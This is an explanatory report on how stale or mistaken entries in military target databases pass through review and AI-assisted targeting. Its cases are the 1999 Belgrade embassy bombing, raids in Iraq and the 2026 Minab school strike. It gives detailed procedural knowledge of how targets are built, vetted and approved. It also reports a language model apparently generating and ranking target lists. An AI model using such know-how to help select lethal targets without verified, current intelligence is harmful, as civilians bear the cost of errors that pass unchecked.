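# How errors in target lists pass through AI-assisted military targeting

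## What is a target list, and where does AI enter the process?

A target list is the set of database records from which an armed force chooses what to attack. Each entry, or target record, identifies a place or person and gives a location and a reason for attack. Militaries build these lists over years, often in peacetime. Much of the work is clerical, as analysts study satellite images, assign categories, fill in fields and pass folders from office to office. The United States and other countries now also use software that combines intelligence from many sources, ranks possible targets and recommends ways to strike them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. Senior officials said such software helped identify the most important ones.

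The software starts from information people have already recorded. The category an analyst gave a building (its label) may be wrong or out of date, and the software may have nothing to check it against. Readers need to know the steps in the targeting process to see where a wrong label can enter and who might notice it.

The American steps are unusually well documented because a 230-page Pentagon manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), became public in 2016. Aftergood (2016) reported this at the time in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. The manual may have a newer edition by now. The doctrine that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) later issued gives the same account of how a target develops.

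### One building, from photograph to strike

Suppose an analyst looking at images of a foreign port notices a long, low building beside a naval pier, with navy trucks at its doors. The analyst concludes that the navy keeps supplies there and proposes an entry in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the Pentagon's main store of information on other countries' forces and infrastructure. The whole port is an "installation", with a number in a register called the Basic Encyclopedia. The building is a "facility" inside the port, with its own suffix, coordinates and category code, which labels its function as naval storage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the facility, rather than the installation, as the unit that officers vet and validate.

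Few people are allowed to write that label. For facilities, the Pentagon assigns each subject to a "responsible producer", an intelligence office that normally has sole authority to create, change or delete records on that subject. Anyone else who spots a mistake sends that office a change request.

A command planning for a possible war can then nominate the building and open an electronic target folder, which takes much of its data from MIDB. Target specialists ("targeteers") add images, a description of the building and what it does for the enemy, and a prediction of what its loss would achieve. Other staff check that the folder meets the standard, and the building then goes on a list of candidates.

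The next step is supposed to be vetting, a check on whether the intelligence is accurate. The command sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which have ten working days to answer, or 48 hours in urgent cases. Each agency uses intelligence from its own field to vote on whether the building performs the function listed in the database. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree, or abstain if it lacks information.

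But the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders attack targets without vetting them, though they write that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated" and advise it above all for riskier targets, such as those in cities. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, vetting was still optional in 2026, and it remained unclear whether anyone had requested it for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Limited capacity is part of the problem. The Joint Chiefs suggest vetting about twenty candidates per session, so that the agencies have time to review them. At that rate, it would take a hundred sessions to vet the 2,000 targets that US forces hit in Iran within 96 hours, according to the Pentagon AI chief's sworn account in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Most of the vetting therefore has to happen before the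 war starts, unless commands ask for bigger and faster sessions, which the manual permits if they give reasons.

Validation is a separate check of whether attacking the building would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. A legal adviser makes a recommendation and a senior officer decides. If the building passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to it. Officers validate the building again before an attack, because the circumstances around it change.

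Militaries also keep a no-strike list of places that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as schools and hospitals. Checking a target against this list helps only if someone has entered the protected place, so a clinic that the database still records as naval storage will pass the check.

Staff also estimate how many civilians an attack might harm, using population density tables from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other sources. A storehouse presumably gets a low estimate. Certified analysts measure the latitude, longitude and elevation of the point where the weapon should land, and these coordinates can be exact to the meter even if the target is mislabeled. Others work out which weapon would be suitable.

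Commands then nominate the building, a board merges and ranks the nominations, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the result. Reviewers would check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to former military leaders and experts in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If a target looked odd, they would commonly send it for closer study with computer vision, software that analyzes images.

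After the strike, analysts estimate the physical damage, how well the building can still perform its function, and the effect on the enemy's wider supply system. They may recommend a second attack. They use the function listed in the target's record, so destroying a mislabeled building can still count as a success. Such a mistake should surface in the separate assessment of civilian harm. In 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called that assessment an operational imperative but conceded that their own assessment literature did not yet cover it.

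Years may pass between a target's listing and the strike. Each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind its targets may be. A target whose intelligence is older than that should come off the list until the agencies have vetted it again and officers have revalidated it. Within the limit, the Joint Chiefs want new vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in the target's function.

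The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which planners prepare a target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "targets of opportunity", such as a missile launcher that a drone finds on a road during the fighting. The same general standards apply, but the staff have minutes or hours to work, and the Joint Chiefs accept that the staff may know less about such a target before a strike. The staff have fresh imagery of the launcher but hardly any folder on it, while the storehouse's thick folder may be out of date.

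### MIDB and its late replacement

Almost all of these steps read from MIDB or write to it. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, described a system more than twenty years old that relied heavily on people to update records by hand and lacked the capacity for all the information that forces needed. MIDB also connected to hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations tools. These connections matter most here because a stale entry in MIDB can be read in many places.

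In 2018 the DIA began work on a successor to MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The agency wants MARS to automate data intake, track forces as they move and include publicly available information, which MIDB does not contain. It planned to run both systems side by side for several years without making significant upgrades to MIDB, so any delay to MARS means MIDB stays in use longer without them.

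Defense One (2024) reported that MARS would become fully operational about a year later than planned. In Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, the program's chief put the date at early 2026, with MIDB to retire once MARS was fully operational. In 2026, The Decoder still described the changeover from MIDB to MARS as years behind schedule and reported that at least two other intelligence databases had never been linked to the authoritative target database.

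### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone video with machine learning. The company Palantir later built it into the Maven Smart System, which more than 100,000 personnel now use (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of its appeal is that it puts on one screen the data that officers used to move by hand between eight or nine programs to build the case for a target. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

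The fullest public description of that screen is in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), a newsletter essay that draws on product demonstrations, conference talks and training material. The officer sees a map, or else a board with a column for each stage of targeting, and individual targets move across the board from left to right. Set against the steps above, the accounts by Artificial Bureaucracy and Klare give roughly this picture:

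| Step | What Maven reportedly does | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Detects and tracks objects in satellite and drone images | Computer vision |
| Assembling the intelligence | Combines radar, imagery, communications and other sources in one picture | Data fusion |
| Nomination | Turns a point on the map into a formal detection in three clicks | Workflow software |
| Listing and ranking | Produces lists by type (radar stations, say) and ranks them by importance | Language model on top of the other parts |
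| Review and approval | Moves the target through the columns and sends the package to an officer | Workflow software; people judge |
| Choice of weapon | Offers ranked combinations of unit or aircraft and munition | Recommendation software |
| Damage assessment | Goes through damage reports and produces new lists | Probably the language model, with the other parts |

Neither account describes a function that checks whether an old record is still accurate. Both rely largely on what the seller and the Pentagon have chosen to show, so the right-hand column is a reconstruction.

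The language model is the most disputed part. Palantir and the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude in late 2024, and the Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. Artificial Bureaucracy says that no language model detects targets or matches weapons to them, and that its work is to summarize documents and answer queries. Klare, however, writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate and rank target lists, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. These accounts may be compatible. If an officer asks for every missile battery in a province, ranked by importance, the language model produces a target list, even if each item on it comes from a record or a detection in which the model had no part. The public evidence is not enough to confirm this reading.

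Maven has clearly reduced the number of people involved. Artificial Bureaucracy reports that in army exercises, twenty soldiers using Maven handled a volume of work that had occupied about two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Maven is a decision-support system because, in the accounts above, an officer still picks from the options. Such software analyzes, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. Under the definition used in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. David Deptula, a retired US general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, made the same distinction in an interview with Task & Purpose, between AI "supporting" and AI "controlling" the sequence from finding a target to striking it.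 The distinction concerns who decides, not whether that person has correct information. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that the word "support" already assumes the software helps.

### Retrieving old records and learning from labels

For the study of errors, a more important distinction is whether a system only retrieves, meaning that it searches, filters and ranks existing records. Such a system can work by fixed rules, like the older military tools that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, which calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and give the same answer every time. A system that only retrieves cannot propose a building that is not already in the database, however sophisticated its ranking.

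Other systems learn from examples that people have labeled. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. The model then processes cases that no analyst has examined and nominates new targets from among them. Israel's Lavender, which reportedly rated people in Gaza as likely militants, is one such system.

Maven uses both learned recognition and retrieval. It needs computer vision to recognize the launcher on the road, which has no record, but it probably relies on retrieval for a storehouse that has been in MIDB for fifteen years. Dolos' *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a newsletter essay on the Iran war, contains a similar guess that Maven may have pulled some recommendations from a database of targets that officers had already validated.

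Now let the navy leave the storehouse. A fishing cooperative moves in, installs cold rooms and sends refrigerated trucks in and out all day. Nobody changes the record. "Naval storage" has become an upstream error, a mistake that sits in the data before any recommending system uses it. (The analyst did nothing wrong. The building changed.)

When war begins, an officer asks the software for all naval storage in the port. The software lists the building and suggests a weapon, and the building is included in a package for approval. A wrong record has now led to a wrong recommendation, which is called error propagation. Correcting the record at any earlier point would have prevented it.

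The process can amplify an error in two ways. First, the building's folder may by now hold four agency votes, a lawyer's opinion and a high ranking. These all rely on the original entry, which was once true but is now out of date. A reviewer with little time sees a well-documented target, so the error has gained credibility. Second, engineers may use the database to train a model. Suppose they give it fifty examples of naval storage, five of which are really cold stores. The model may learn to treat refrigerated trucks as a sign of naval storage and nominate thirty more cold stores along the coast. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real mechanism by which a few wrong labels produce many wrong targets. Correcting the five records afterwards does not change the model until someone retrains it.

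## How do errors get into target records, and why do they survive review?

The storehouse error arose in the simplest way, when the building's use changed and nobody updated its record. Errors get into target records in several other ways, and most don't require anyone to be especially careless.

The location in a record can be a bad guess. An analyst may know what a building is and even its address, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, which someone has to work out. A record can also cover too large an area. If an analyst draws one outline around a barracks with a clinic inside its fence, the clinic gets labeled military too. The record for the school in Minab seems to have had this problem as well as missing a change of use. Artificial Bureaucracy reports that a wall had separated the school from a Revolutionary Guard compound years before, but that a DIA database still classified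 the building as military.

When the target is a person, a common mistake is to attach a suspicion to the wrong one. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) mentions a special operations unit in Afghanistan that confused a local political operative with an insurgent who used a pseudonym. Telephone intercepts, which may well have located the phone correctly, then led the unit to attack an election convoy.

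Finally, somebody may have the right information and file it where nobody who builds or reviews targets will look.

### Belgrade: from a street address to coordinates

The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999 involved a change of use, a badly inferred location and a lost correction. It is unusually well documented because senior officials had to explain it to China and to Congress. Analysts worked from maps and databases, without AI, so each mistake is fairly easy to trace.

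NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, and NATO commanders wanted more targets. In March 1999, CIA officers began to consider the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. They had its correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, which multiple sources had supplied, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999). But none of the three maps the officers used showed the headquarters.

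In *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17*, Pickering (1999) told the Chinese government that an intelligence officer then marked two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party on a 1997 US government map. All three had known addresses and stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard and assumed that the street numbers there would match. This method works only if buildings on parallel streets are numbered in step, odd and even numbers stay on the same sides, and the sequence continues when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade.

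Soldiers learn this technique to get an approximate position in the field. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) told a House committee that nobody should use it for aerial targeting. The technique led the officer to the wrong building, the Chinese embassy, some 300 meters from the right one (440 meters according to Artificial Bureaucracy, citing Lindsay).

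The guess then became a set of coordinates, which do not show how they were obtained. The nomination went through three review meetings at the CIA, where nobody explained or questioned the method. The package contained no warning about the location, so the error took on what Tenet called "the mantle of fact". The CIA did not normally assemble such packages on its own and had no guidelines for the officers who did.

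The package went to the Pentagon and the US European Command at the same time. Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, gave the department's account in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*. The officials who approved targets asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, what part it played in the war and how to limit harm to anything nearby. They did not normally ask whether the target was in the right building, because they assumed that earlier staff had checked. Hamre thought senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had said how it was found. This is plausible because the method was so unsuited to the job, though it is a judgment made in hindsight.

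Other intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington, but in this case they did not. Hamre, answering questions beside Tenet, said that what looked like a complete package had come from the field and people took it at face value. Tenet said everybody assumed someone else would validate it.

The reviewers were careful about the questions they did ask. Hamre said planners had noticed a nearby athletic facility and chosen midnight for the attack so that the facility would be empty. Analysts also studied satellite images of the building, which showed a block of five or six stories, a lower part like a warehouse and a fence, with no flag or seal visible from above. These features were consistent with a procurement headquarters. A B-2 bomber then dropped five bombs on the coordinates, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff.

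### Why the no-strike check found nothing

The embassy had moved from Old Belgrade to New Belgrade in 1996. The 1997 American map still showed it at the old site and showed an unidentified building at the new one. Of the two commercial maps, the one from 1996 did not show the embassy at either site, and the one from 1989 predated the move. Tenet thought that much of the press coverage exaggerated the importance of outdated maps by blaming them for the error, because city maps are always out of date and targeting staff depend on databases.

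The databases of the DIA, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) and the European Command all lacked the embassy's new location, according to a staff message from the CIA (1999). Every database that listed the embassy put it about four miles from its actual location. Pickering explained that the agencies had not built their target and no-strike databases independently, so the old address had spread from one to another.

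Staff searched the no-strike list for protected places near the coordinates, a point in New Belgrade, and found none. The no-strike check is supposed to test the target record independently, but here both relied on the same stale data, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake in either.

A no-strike list can catch a misidentified building only if that building is on the list, a limit the official accounts don't mention. Tenet said that accurate databases would have exposed the misidentification. He was probably right, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's lines had met at an ordinary office block, the target would have passed a check against even a perfect no-strike list.

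Many people knew where the embassy was. American officials had visited it, and its address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. Three days after the bombing, officials told reporters that they had searched message files and found no report of the move. Investigators later found one from 1997 that gave the correct address. The report was mainly about something else, and nobody had entered the address in a database. When a reporter asked at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing who was responsible for reporting such a move, an official answered "Anybody", but in practice nobody seems to have taken responsibility for it.

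Tenet said that agencies built these databases to catalog targets, not places to avoid. Staff found the upkeep unrewarding, and managers often cut it first when money was short. The priority makes sense from an air force's point of view, since a missile battery missing from the database can kill a pilot. But as a result, no-strike data will tend to be worse than the target data it is supposed to correct.

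### The officer who thought it was the wrong building

One intelligence officer came close to preventing the strike. He had no role in targeting the directorate and had heard of the nomination by chance. He remembered information from a few years earlier that put its headquarters a block from the nominated building. On Tuesday, May 4, he called an officer at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support him. But he did not know the building was on the target list, and he left for two days of training without passing on what he had found.

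He returned on Friday afternoon and learned that the bombing was planned for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and by the time he reached another one in Naples, the aircraft was on its way. According to Tenet, the people in Europe thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. Recollections of the call differ. Artificial Bureaucracy, again following Lindsay, adds that someone asked the officer about collateral damage and he could not put a concern into words.

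Hamre told the committee that officers down the line had the authority to stop a strike when late information cast doubt on it, and had used it several times in the campaign. A lack of authority therefore does not explain why this strike went ahead. The officer could say only that the building was probably misidentified in the folder. He didn't know what it was, and he did not suspect an embassy. The procedures gave people in Naples a reason to stop for a protected site or a risk to civilians, and his doubt did not seem to fit either.

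### How far to trust the official account

China flatly rejected Pickering's explanation, The Independent reported, and state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal. In October 1999 the newspapers *The Observer* and *Politiken* published a joint investigation that concluded the bombing was deliberate, according to the encyclopedia article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. The disagreement has lasted, and The Strategy Bridge's *Not a “New Era”* describes Chinese leaders as sincerely disbelieving the American explanation, especially because they rate American weapons and intelligence so highly.

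The bombs hit the coordinates in the folder, as they would have on either account, so their accuracy is little help in deciding between the two. A better reason for caution is that most of the detailed public evidence comes from the government that dropped the bombs. The House committee's staff reviewed the original targeting documents, and the committee interviewed the doubting officer and the people who took his calls. Its chairman thought the calls were a case of simple miscommunication. The review was a real check, but a US committee carried it out, and some details remained classified.

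*Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet had issued a secret paper in March 1999, before the bombing, calling for accurate and current databases. Officials therefore did not invent the database problem afterwards as an excuse, though Tenet's paper cannot show what anyone knew about this building. The review was flawed whether the wrong target was listed by mistake or deliberately, because its checks could not have caught either.

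The official error rate may be too low. NATO attacked more than 900 targets, and Hamre counted 30 cases of unintended damage. The embassy strike was the only one he knew of in which planners had mistaken another building for a legitimate target, but he had not yet found the cause of 14 of the others. Some errors may also be missing from the count. Bombing an embassy attracts attention, but a strike on the wrong office block, empty at midnight, might produce no complaint and never be recorded as an error.

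### Circular reporting and thick folders

Circular reporting occurs when several sources seem to confirm a claim but all go back to a single source. The European Command's check in 1999 was an almost pure example. Tenet said the Command's database review only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a NIMA analyst had entered in the database. This could catch a typing error but not a wrong building, because both sets of coordinates came from the same guess.

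Lindsay, a Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war, applies the term to the whole review. In his account, as Artificial Bureaucracy summarizes it, each validation relied on the one before. The supporting documents piled up and looked like many separate checks, though they repeated a single error. The finished slide looked as well vetted as hundreds of others that had led to strikes without incident.

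At the Pentagon briefing, a reporter asked whether the targeting had relied on a single source, and an official insisted that it had not. Multiple sources supported the street address, but not the match between that address and the building. When one field in a record is well confirmed, the other fields can look more reliable than they are.

In 2007 and 2008, Lindsay served at the headquarters of a Navy SEAL-led special operations task force in western Iraq that carried out more than 200 raids in six months. He describes how reports lost their origins on the way into a target folder. Staff deliberately disguised sensitive sources, for example by presenting a telephone intercept as a report from an agent. They had good security reasons, but a reader who saw the same intercept in both forms could easily count it twice. Some officers who ran informants emailed their reports outside the official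 filing system or passed the information on by word of mouth, which left little to audit later.

Target records could also rest on weak evidence. Informants sometimes named people to settle grudges or earn money, and some reports were vague enough to incriminate almost any Iraqi man. Analysts drew charts of insurgent networks in which a link might be labeled only "associated", so someone who delivered goods to an insurgent could look like a member of the group. The charts also helped units persuade headquarters to approve a raid, because a person with many links looked important.

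Headquarters was supposed to set priorities and have its units look for targets that matched. Lindsay found that the units usually chose people to pursue and then used the guidance from headquarters to justify the choice. Headquarters' list of the ten most important targets was divided evenly among three units to avoid any appearance of favoritism.

All this ended up in a set of slides called a target intelligence package. Lindsay writes that the target then became a black box, because the slides presented a "bad guy" and left out the doubts and choices behind that label. The task force had more ways to build up a target than to check the result. According to the summary of his later work in Artificial Bureaucracy, as a hunt went on and the folder grew, staff became reluctant to ask whether a target might be a potential ally, or not an insurgent at all.

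A thick folder is evidence against a target being harmless only if the analysts were looking for signs of harmlessness and would have written them down. If they were, weeks of watching a man gave them more chances to notice such signs. In western Iraq, the SEALs questioned informants narrowly about suspected targets, and what they learned about local politics stayed in separate systems or went unrecorded, so the thickness of a folder mostly reflected how much work had gone into the hunt.

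Lindsay (2020), in *Information Technology and Military Power*, blames the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade on poor coordination and the trouble in Iraq on an insular culture. The two cases suggest that the remedy depends on the cause. A call to someone who knew Belgrade might have saved the embassy, but better coordination inside the task force in Iraq would have done less good if most of the people involved shared the same assumptions. Lindsay's account of Iraq covers only one unit, his job there was to promote alternatives to raids, and he could not measure how often the raids hit the wrong people.

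### The leadership strikes of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq again combined precise weapons with poor information, this time with people as the targets. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. None of the fifty killed the intended person, according to Artificial Bureaucracy. The intelligence about the leaders' locations was wrong.

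The total does not separate leaders who had left the site from those who had never been there. A record of where a person is can go out of date in an hour, while a record of what a building is may stay correct for decades. A faster strike helps if the leader is about to leave, but not if the informant was wrong from the start.

Artificial Bureaucracy blames the speed of the process, which it describes as the fastest American targeting cycle up to that time. Speed probably did make it harder to notice that the intelligence was failing. But the Belgrade error survived about three weeks of work, three CIA meetings and reviews on two continents. Extra time would have helped there only if someone had used it to check how the street address had been turned into a point on the map.

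## What went wrong in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building used to belong to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and an American database kept the military label for about ten years after the base gave the building up. The school's target record was probably right at first, unlike the record for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which was wrong from the start because the embassy had never been a procurement headquarters.

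Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures, reported as at least 175 in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* and as 168 children and 14 adults in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The two lower counts are probably closer to the truth because they nearly agree and are more detailed.

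The missiles were almost certainly American. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video for the Post and said it appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. Reuters reported on March 5 that an internal military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who directed the war as head of US Central Command, conceded on May 19 that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump still said in late June that he did not think it was "us".

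The missiles probably hit the building that planners had chosen. If they had strayed, the fault would lie in the weapon and not in the target record. In an AP story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran on March 6, experts said the tight pattern of damage was consistent with a targeted airstrike. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the building was an approved target. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the school was hit by mistake. But The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that the DIA had labeled the school building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command.

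### A building that left the base

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times gives the same years. The Post, working with outside experts, dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

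Other changes were visible from above. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that the school had three public entrances, and that someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and colored the walls blue and pink. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022 new walls also separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it. Public sources were enough to locate the school. It had a website and was active on social media, and according to Semafor, Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings.

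Still, the site was less clear-cut than an ordinary school. It stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation. An AP assessment carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July placed the school in the same walled compound as a Guard base, and Cooper testified that it was on an active cruise missile base. These descriptions may be consistent with the dividing wall if an outer wall still enclosed both the school and the base. A union representative who had taught in Iran for 18 years said the school was one of more than thirty with the same name, set up for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions. She added that children are civilians whatever their families do.

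An analyst who saw the outer wall, or knew of the Guard's connection with the school, might have mistaken the whole compound for one military site. That only partly excuses the error, because officers are supposed to vet and validate targets building by building, so the base next door could not justify labeling the school as military.

Published accounts disagree on how the building was labeled. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, describes a naval facility. The Post's source, who said the building was an approved target, said someone had identified it as a factory. The sources may have seen different documents, or one may have misremembered. If the factory account is right, the error went beyond a missed change of use, because someone had assigned the building a function it may never have had.

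### The note from 2019

According to The Decoder, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's headline describes the note as calling the building a school, but the article mentions only changes at the site. This matters because a reader could dismiss a vague remark about new walls more easily than a note that identified a school.

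Like the 1997 report with the Belgrade embassy's correct address, the note was stored where the people who built targets would not see it. It is not publicly known whether the analyst also sent a change request to the office responsible for the record, or which office that was. A person familiar with the process told the Post that it was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. This person may have been unsure only because they had not seen the record. It is also plausible that each office left the update to the other, since many DIA analysts work inside Central Command.

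The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, according to The Decoder. The imagery's age is a weak explanation for the error. A photograph from 2012 would have shown part of a military base, but by about 2019, when this imagery would have been taken, the wall had stood for at least three years and the play area for about two. The imagery should therefore have shown a building with its own entrances and a sports field, and an analyst did notice the change in 2019.

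Reviewers could still have missed the signs that the building was a school. Semafor describes the changes in the images as subtle and says a reviewer had little reason to doubt the target without comparing newer photographs with older ones. Painted walls and a playground are also much easier to pick out once a viewer knows the building is a school. The image was old, but whoever used it also seems to have looked for a naval facility and found something that could pass for one.

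Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder. No public account describes what those reviews involved. Everybody may have followed the rules, which call for new vetting of a reasonably recent record only after an observed change. The analyst's observation was in a different tool, so a reviewer working from the target database could honestly report no known change.

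Minab was probably not an isolated case. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. He did not think this excused a command from verifying its intelligence, whatever state the database was in.

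### The checks before the first day

A lack of time to check targets during the fighting does not explain the strike on the school, because it came too early in the war. Livingstone, citing the Post, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is about one every 86 seconds. But the provincial governor put the school strike at about 10:45 in the morning, roughly an hour after the first attacks. A father who lost two sons told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile struck. On either account, officers had almost certainly approved the target before the war began.

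Any rush that affected this record therefore happened during the preparations. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, but planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. The Post's source did not know whether the school was one of them. Israel supplied many of the locations on the two countries' lists, according to two people familiar with the planning. The Israeli military says it has found no connection between its forces and the strike, and the DIA's label suggests the error was in an American record.

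Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because the operation was so large and fast. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Both statements are about what usually happens or should happen. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet them.

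Reviewers should also have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets over 48 hours without a break, it would have had just under three minutes for each. This is a rough lower bound, because Central Command presumably had several teams and may have spread the work over a longer period. Three minutes is enough to confirm that a folder is complete, but it is not much time to find an older photograph, compare it with a new one and search the web for whatever now occupies the building.

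In Cohen's July report for CNN, sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes that included the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence.

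If CNN's sources are right, the software's age alert worked, and people overrode it. In the Belgrade case, by contrast, nothing in the folder showed how weak the evidence for the location was. An age alert doesn't show that a record is wrong, though, and most old records of naval bases are presumably still correct. Commanders who saw the same warning on hundreds of targets might have come to treat it as routine. But if the intelligence was past the command's age limit, the target should have come off the list.

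Specialists in civilian harm might have provided another check. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site before the strike and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Livingstone cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. It is hard to know whether a full team would have caught the error. If its members had started from the database's label, they would have estimated the harm from hitting a naval building. They would have had to examine the site afresh to find the school.

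### What part did AI play?

People began arguing about AI's role within days of the strike. Some suspected that AI had picked out the school, while others thought AI was irrelevant because people had made the mistake. Later reports described Maven as passing on a record that people had made, and some of the sources also said that staff had relied on the software instead of checking.

The suspicion that AI chose the school grew out of reports that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude to select targets in Iran. Futurism wrote on March 11 that the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny that AI had a role in the strike. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The main reports since then have quoted no one who says it did.

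The DIA's label is good evidence against this idea. If the building was already in the target database as a military facility, software did not need to discover it. A former senior defense official told the Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. This does not fully rule the idea out, because software could in principle have proposed some of the locations that planners added in the final weeks.

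Maven's mistakes in recognizing objects, which critics sometimes point to, have little bearing on Minab unless image recognition produced the school's label, and none of the reports about the strike suggests that it did. Livingstone cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, of about 60% accuracy for Maven against 84% for human analysts. These figures would matter a great deal if the target were a truck on a road.

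On March 18, Semafor argued against blaming AI for the strike and blamed humans in its headline. Its sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. They argued that the compound was a fixed target, which people would have chosen in advance from a list built over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Much of this describes normal practice, from which Semafor inferred what had probably happened in Minab.

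Livingstone presents Semafor's report as confirming the judgment of Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and thought the missile had gone to the coordinates it was given. But Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the strike, and both accounts were informed guesses, so their agreement did not confirm either one. Later reporting has, however, supported their main point, that the underlying data was out of date.

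Semafor's evidence suggests that people created the error. Software may still have played a part afterwards, because a fixed target from an old list could easily pass through Maven's ranking and recommendations.

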